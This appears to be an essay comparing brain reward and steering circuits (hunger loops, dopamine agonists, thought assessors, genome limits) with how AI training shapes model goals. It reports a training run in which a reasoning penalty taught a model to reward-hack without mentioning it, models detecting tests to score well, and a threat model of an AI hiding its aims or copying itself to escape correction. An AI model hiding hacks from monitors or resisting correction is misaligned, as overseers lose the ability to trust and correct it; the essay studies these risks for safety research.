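The same argument applies to any strategy that works everywhere, including honestly trying to do what the user wants. Variety favors general rules over narrow ones, but it doesn't determine which general rule a model learns. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives similar to reward seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks.

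### A penalty in the wrong place

Developers can read much of what a reasoning model thinks before it answers and use it to check why the model did something. A reward that acts on this text can make it a less reliable check. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

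Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned hacks went from about 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

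The reward values make this unsurprising. Suppose a successful hack or honest solution earns a reward of 1, mentioning a hack subtracts 0.5, and honest attempts succeed 30 percent of the time. Hacking openly then earns 0.5, hacking silently earns 1, and honest work earns 0.3 on average. The penalty was meant to discourage hacking, but it mostly encouraged the model to hack without mentioning it. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

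### Gambling on dopamine drugs

A side effect of some Parkinson's drugs shows what can happen when a brain's broadcast signal is too strong. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and *dopamine agonists* treat it by activating dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

In a study published in 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada, each at a single point in time. Of those taking an agonist, 17.1 percent had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9 percent of the others. Among all the patients, 5.7 percent shopped compulsively and 5.0 percent had a gambling problem. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed French patients for several years and reported in 2018 that about 52 percent of those who had ever taken an agonist developed such a problem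 within five years, compared with 12 percent of those who had never taken one. The problems gradually faded after patients stopped the drug. Neither study assigned the drugs at random, but people who take agonists for restless legs can develop the same problems, so Parkinson's disease alone cannot explain them.

One explanation involves the dips in dopamine that follow disappointing results. An agonist keeps stimulating the receptors during a dip, so the brain may learn less from losses than from wins. Suppose a bet wins 1 with a probability of 0.4 and loses 1 with a probability of 0.6. Its average value is −0.2, and a learner that treats gains and losses alike settles there. If negative errors count for only half as much, the learned value V settles where

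0.4 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.6 × (1 + V),

which gives about 0.14. A losing bet now seems worth taking. In a 2004 experiment by Michael Frank and colleagues, Parkinson's patients on dopamine medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, and patients off medication showed the reverse.

The disease also damages some dopamine pathways more than others. It tends to affect the movement areas of the striatum before the ventral striatum, which is more involved in reward. A drug in the blood reaches both, so a dose that restores movement may be too much for the ventral striatum.

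The comparison with AI training is loose, because the drug distorts the signal itself, whereas o3's grader could score every answer correctly without determining what the model was learning to follow. But in both cases the signal does not specify which behavior it will strengthen. The same kind of drug leads one patient to gamble and another to shop, though most patients do neither.

### What narrows the choice

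Training can include cases where two rules give different answers. In the two-feature network, adding examples in which the second feature appears alone and the correct output is 1 leaves only one solution, with weights of 0 and 1. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels made the coin-collecting agent much less likely to miss it. At Anthropic, adding more varied situations to safety training also reduced the misbehavior that chat training had left in place.

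Training on new examples is a much weaker remedy for reward seeking. A model that correctly predicts its grader gets a high reward on every new example too, so it is never penalized for seeking reward. Tests outside training have a related problem. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognized a conflict between grader and user as a test, and sided with the user because they expected that to score well. Changing a model's beliefs through documents avoids some of this, but the researchers doubt it will keep working on models that can detect the change.

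Richer feedback helps when the missing information concerns the task. In one of Allchin's harder tasks, the network had to track a remainder after division by 5. He added an extra symbol at each step that revealed the hidden state 10 percent of the time and was random otherwise. With this symbol, the network earned 90 percent of the best possible reward. When it also had to predict the symbol, it earned 93 percent, and its score on much longer streams rose from 61 to 80 percent. Much of the benefit came from just seeing the symbol, but the prediction task added a training signal for tracking the state, which the final reward had not supplied.

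Google's accident shows that more feedback is not always better, because the penalty gave the model extra information about the wrong thing. Correcting the reward so that it no longer favors hacks is more direct, and it was one of the measures that worked at Anthropic, though developers can close only the loopholes they know about. The Price equation could help them find others, because they can measure how strongly an unwanted trait correlates with reward before the trait becomes common.

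Separate rewards for separate aims could let developers see some conflicts between those aims and change the balance. For example, if one answer scores 1 for success and 0 for honesty, and another scores 0 and 1, their totals are equal, so training on the totals alone would not favor either. But a model can still learn to score well with each grader without achieving the intended aim, and none of these experiments tested whether a model trained with separate rewards is less likely to learn the wrong rule.

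## Does the brain show that powerful AI can be steered this way?

Beren Millidge argues that the brain proves a powerful learning system can have strong outside controls. Research on hunger supports him, since activating 800 neurons can redirect a mouse's behavior. There is weaker evidence that these controls are simple, or that they would keep working on a system able to understand and change them.

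### The argument from hunger

In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Millidge reasons roughly as follows:

1. The human cortex is a very large and capable learning system.
2. A few loops in the hypothalamus change what that system pursues many times a day, without retraining it and without making its behavior incoherent.
3. Such loops are older than the cortex, and insects have them too, so the method behind them is probably simple.
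4. Some learning algorithm must therefore give an outside controller powerful levers over its goals, and engineers could find it.

He adds that people rarely fight these loops. A hungry person looks for food and doesn't treat the hunger as an attack on their other goals. If AI systems had similar controls, developers could correct a mistaken reward while a system ran. They could also make the system stop when it had achieved enough, as a person stops looking for food after a meal.

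The feeding experiments in mice are good evidence for the second step, at least for basic needs. The third step is less certain. Millidge describes the loops as mostly simple PID controllers, which are standard engineering devices that measure the gap between a quantity and its target and act to close it. Steven Byrnes argues in *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback* that hunger is feedback control only in a broad sense, without a clear target or error signal. Old circuits aren't necessarily simple either, since natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to add to them.

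People rarely fight hunger, but this is weak evidence that hunger controls their behavior, because eating seldom conflicts with anything else they want. Cases where it does conflict are more informative. Hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, and some people with bulimia vomit after eating, which gets rid of some of the calories. Millidge lists bulimia as an exception, along with severe depression, in which mood fails to return to its normal level.

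His second example is puberty. In *Human sexuality as test case for alignment* (2022), Millidge points out that the sex drive appears after a decade or more of learning that natural selection could not control. Most people want sex before they have had any, so the reward of past sex cannot have taught them to want it, though they do have to learn the skills. He concludes that the drive contains little information. The forum version, *Human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment*, adds that hormones are too diffuse and "low-bandwidth" to rewire particular synapses.

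A simple hormone could trigger a complex drive, because a short message can select a behavior that would take far more bits to describe. The hormone could turn on an elaborate circuit that development had already built.

Moral ideals are a harder case than hunger or sex, and Millidge's own account of them limits his argument. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he proposes that people learn values such as fairness mainly through language and culture, and that these values are "only loosely coupled to deeper innate human drives". Once people have enough food, water and shelter, their innate rewards become sparse, and much of what they pursue has other sources. If so, few drives serve moral ideals directly, and the hypothalamus's control of eating through a simple loop is much weaker evidence that such a loop could keep an AI system honest.

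Byrnes disagrees about where values come from. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which summarizes his 2026 revision of a series of posts, he argues that all human desires, including compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate rewards. If the game-playing program MuZero always received a reward of zero, he writes, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. That is true of a program that learns only from reward, but children also copy other people (though an innate drive may make copying attractive). His biological evidence is more persuasive. Researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression.

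### Linking instincts to ideas

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem* includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain's volume. He thinks it learns from scratch, so its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The *Steering Subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify most of its circuits, which supply reflexes, drives and rewards.

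Scientists disagree about learning from scratch. Byrnes says many people who build brain models agree with him. He expects opposition from most evolutionary psychologists, who think the cortex has specialized innate parts, and from researchers who compare evolution to pretraining a language model.

If he is right, genes cannot connect the cortical neurons for "spider" to a fear circuit, because no one can predict before birth which neurons those will be. The problem is worse for modern ideas. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organization Convergent Research and once worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, gives the example of feeling ashamed if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admired. No innate circuit can contain the concept of a scientist.

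Byrnes's answer is a loop with three stages. A *thought generator*, roughly the cortex, produces a thought, which can be a memory, a plan or an interpretation of what the person sees. *Thought assessors*, the small learned predictors from his account of the salt experiment, then evaluate it. He thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them, each predicting one innate signal, such as the one for flinching or crying. Finally, the Steering Subsystem combines the predictions with information about the body to produce a *valence*, a single number for how good the thought is. The thought stays and can guide action if its valence is high, and is replaced by another if its valence is low.

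### Fear of spiders

Byrnes used fear of spiders as his main example in an earlier post, *Inner alignment in the brain*. The superior colliculus, a second visual system in the midbrain, can detect a small dark thing scuttling nearby. Innate circuits then trigger a flinch and a faster heartbeat, without needing a concept of a spider. Meanwhile, the cortex processes the same sight through its own visual system, and its learned neurons for "spider" become active.

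A thought assessor for flinching learns which cortical activity comes just before a flinch. Suppose its prediction is the sum of the weights of the active concepts, and each event changes those weights by half of the prediction error. A person first sees a spider in the kitchen, so "spider" and "kitchen" are both active. The prediction is 0 and the person flinches, which counts as 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. On the next two visits to the kitchen, there is no spider and no flinch. The weight for "kitchen" falls to 0.25 and then 0.125, while the weight for "spider" stays at 0.5. With more experience, the weight for "spider" approaches 1 and the weight for "kitchen" approaches 0.

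Now a friend says, "There's a spider on your back." The superior colliculus has detected nothing, but the words activate the "spider" neurons, and the assessor predicts a flinch. The assessor can generalize from real spiders to the word because the cortex has already learned to associate the two. The Steering Subsystem receives only the assessor's prediction, and it can respond as it would to a real threat. Marblestone used a similar example to explain the theory to Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025).

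The same prediction can affect plans. If the person thinks about reaching into a woodpile, spiders may come to mind, and the predicted flinch lowers the thought's valence. The thought of putting on gloves first might then replace it. The flinch changed the assessor's weights, while valence selects among thoughts the cortex can already produce. In Byrnes's theory, valence also trains the thought generator.

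Nobody has identified thought assessors in the human brain, but some animal circuits resemble them. Marblestone notes that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning center. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor, so the brain must compare the note with a learned memory before it produces the signal. These error signals are weaker when the bird sings to a mate. The findings are evidence that some animal brains use separate teaching signals and rewards that depend on learned content, but they do not show that the human brain links abstract ideas to instincts in the way Byrnes proposes.

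Learning can also overrule an instinct. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover brain mechanism helps overcome fear* describes mice that ran for shelter when a shadow expanded overhead, like an approaching bird of prey. After the shadow repeatedly appeared without harm, they learned to stop fleeing, and the circuit responsible includes pathways from visual areas of the cortex. So the older and newer parts of the brain influence each other, although *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that the cortex still has to act on behavior through older circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord.

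### Where the coarseness is

Marblestone thinks the brain's most valuable lesson for AI is its variety of training signals. AI developers tend to use mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next token. He suggests that evolution may have given different brain areas many specific goals that turn on at different ages, which would help explain how people learn so much from so little experience.

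*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, preprint, February 2026) looks for this complexity in recent atlases of the mouse brain, which classify neurons by which genes are active in them. Learning regions such as the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but they mostly repeat the same cell types. The steering regions, which are the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby deep regions, have far more types. In the learning regions, the number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons, while in the steering regions it grows faster. Chen and Macosko conclude that the steering regions act as a "high-dimensional" reward function, with separate circuits for many dangers and needs.

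The atlases are strong evidence that these regions contain a great deal of specialized machinery, but weaker evidence that most of it computes rewards. One of Chen and Macosko's examples is swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit times the movements of dozens of muscles and coordinates them with breathing. Cell types that exist for swallowing don't add to the variety of rewards. Stimulation experiments are more relevant, because activating particular cells in rodents can cause thirst, itch, nausea or the effects of social isolation. The agreement with Byrnes and Marblestone is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea and thank both men for discussions.

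If this picture is roughly right, the brain's steering is coarse mainly in its last step. Specialized circuits first combine signals from many sensors and perhaps a thousand assessors, and the result then becomes a valence or a change in a hormone. Even this output has more than one dimension, because each assessor needs its own teaching signal. With a thousand such signals, a brain with about 100 trillion synapses would still have only one for every 100 billion synapses.

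The brain is an example of a narrow channel with an elaborate controller behind it, and that controller takes in a lot of information from the system it controls. A developer who copied only the narrow channel in an AI would still need something to work out what to send through it. A measure of energy stores may be enough to control hunger, but a controller for honesty would need to recognize when the system was deceiving someone.

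### What fits in a genome

The genome's size limits how much of this can be innate. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes in the interview, which allows a full byte per letter.) Even if the whole genome described the brain, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Specifying which of some 86 billion neurons a synapse targets takes about 36 bits, so a complete wiring list would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome.

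The genome therefore cannot list the connections of an adult cortex one by one. It could still give the cortex a lot of innate structure, because a short rule such as "connect to your nearest neighbors" can set billions of synapses. Six billion bits also leave plenty of room for specialized parts, so the limit does not settle the argument between Byrnes and the evolutionary psychologists.

Rewards could take up very little of the genome. Patel suggests that the brain's reward function might be like a thousand lines of computer code. At 50 characters per line and 8 bits per character, that would be 400,000 bits, less than a hundredth of 1 percent of the genome. The real figure is probably higher, because genes have to build the circuit, while code runs on a computer that already exists. Marblestone thinks this is why innate circuits need so many cell types. Neurons of different types can carry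 different surface proteins, which allow genes to control which neurons connect.

Thought assessors would save more space. The genome would need to specify the flinch and its trigger, but not the word "spider", a book about spiders or the woodpile, because learning would add those later.

### Why Byrnes is worried

Byrnes expects that researchers will eventually build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, with learning methods like the brain's. Programmers could give such a system any reward function they chose. If researchers learned how human social drives work, they might be able to build something similar into a machine. But nothing about a powerful Learning Subsystem makes it kind, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows what reward function would stop such an AI from being indifferent to whether people live or die.

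Today, a developer whose agent learns the wrong thing can turn it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes thinks this will work until an AI can plan well enough to treat the developer's correction as an obstacle. It might then hide what it was trying to do, or copy itself somewhere the developer could not reach. Repeated success in correcting weaker systems would be poor evidence that the developer could correct a more capable one. A brain-like AI would also keep learning after its release, so its behavior would depend more on its reward function and the real world than on the training environment its developers designed.

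One of Byrnes's proposals would make corrections faster. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), he suggests giving an AI something close to reward bases, with a separate value for each part of its reward. He was interested in how this could help the people in charge of the AI.

Suppose an AI receives rewards for following instructions and for winning approval. Plan A is worth 0.1 for instructions and 0.8 for approval, a total of 0.9. Plan B is worth 0.4 and 0.2, a total of 0.6. If the AI kept the two values separate, its developers could see that it preferred A because of approval, which they couldn't tell from the totals alone. If they decided that rewarding approval was a mistake, they could remove it from the sum, and B would immediately lead by 0.4 to 0.1. They could also rank each plan by its lower value, so that a plan had to do reasonably well on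 both to win. B would then lead by 0.2 to 0.1.

Byrnes estimates that this would add only a few percent to the computation required. It would not immediately change the policy, so the AI might keep some old habits and still think of plans that the removed reward had favored. He argues that this matters less for safety, because a dangerous new plan would almost certainly have to pass through the value comparison. Whether it would have to depends on the system's design, and today's language models usually write answers without such a comparison. The labels also show only which reward a plan is expected to earn, not how the plan would earn it, so approval won by deceiving someone would look the same as approval won honestly.

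### People who change their own controls

Humans are the closest test of whether a clever system stays under the control of its drives. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight separates those drives from the result that natural selection favored, many descendants. Dynomight scored from 0 to 10 how strongly modern people still pursue seven ancestral goals. The average was 8.2, including 10 for status, 9.5 for bodily needs, 7 for parenting and 6 for friendship. These scores are one person's guesses, but it is hard to argue that people have lost interest in food, sex or status.

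The drives have been much less successful at producing descendants. Contraception lets people satisfy the sex drive without having children, and hardly anyone treats sperm donation as a goal in life, although one Dutch donor may have about 1,000 children. Knowing what a drive evolved for does not make people want that result. An AI could likewise keep pursuing everything its developers rewarded and understand what they had hoped to achieve, but not care about it. One reply is that people still deliberately have children, sometimes at great personal sacrifice, in a world very unlike the one in which the drives evolved. dynomight attributes much of this to culture, which may have no equivalent in an AI.

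Drugs are a more direct challenge to Millidge's argument. Addictive drugs produce the reward without the event that normally earns it. Appetite drugs go further, because a person who has decided to eat less can take one that quiets the hunger neurons. The learned part of the brain is then using its knowledge of the steering part to change it. People could not do this so precisely until they had the science, which is partly why they obeyed hunger for so long. An AI with access to its own code might learn to adjust its steering system much faster.

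Millidge accepts some of this. He notes that people usually interfere with the control loops from outside instead of attacking their goals directly, and he doubts that human obedience would survive if people could modify themselves freely. Many might choose permanent pleasure. A reader of dynomight's essay replied that people accept substitutes for some rewards but not others. A pill that gave the joy of parenthood without a child would strike most people as wrong. If that reaction is reliable, a system can understand its rewards and still care about the things that earn them. But nobody has been offered such a pill, so the evidence is only what people say they would do.

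Some people understand what others feel and what counts as fair but are hardly moved by either. Byrnes takes this as evidence that social drives are separate from intelligence, which means an AI would not acquire them just by becoming more capable. It also shows that the brain's method sometimes fails. If a drive develops normally in 99 people out of 100, those 99 can restrain the one who lacks it, with laws if necessary. But if a developer trains one model and runs a million copies, a failure in training gives every copy the same fault.

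Developers have advantages that natural selection lacked. As Millidge points out in his post on sexuality, they can control an AI's design and training and intervene after its release. They can also test many versions before choosing one. These are good reasons to think developers might do better than evolution, but they are not evidence from the brain.

### Concepts before rewards

Language models also differ from babies, who receive innate rewards while they learn about the world, in that their rewards usually come after they have learned concepts from text. Chen and Macosko see this as a weakness, because developers add the steering to a finished network instead of building an elaborate system of opposing drives.

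Adding the reward after pretraining could also make steering easier. Byrnes proposed thought assessors because genes can't directly specify a learned concept such as friendship. Developers can name the concept in a prompt or look for its direction in the model's activations. Puberty suggests that a late signal can work in a brain too, since a new drive takes hold after years of learning. But the brain already has receptors and circuits for the hormones of puberty, whereas a reward added to a language model has to work with whatever pretraining produced.

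Byrnes doubts that success with language models would carry over to the systems he worries about. He thinks language models get most of their abilities from imitating people, which also makes them more likely to follow instructions sensibly. An AI that learned mainly by pursuing rewards would lack that advantage. His MuZero example, however, is about systems that get all their goals from rewards, so it does not fully apply to language models, which can write kind and helpful text before they have received any reward.

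Marblestone accepts that the value of the brain's example depends on which kind of AI turns out to be the most powerful. He writes in his essay that researchers can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's theory if sufficiently large language models do not need continual learning or a separate model of the world. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not be enough to steer an artificial superintelligence.
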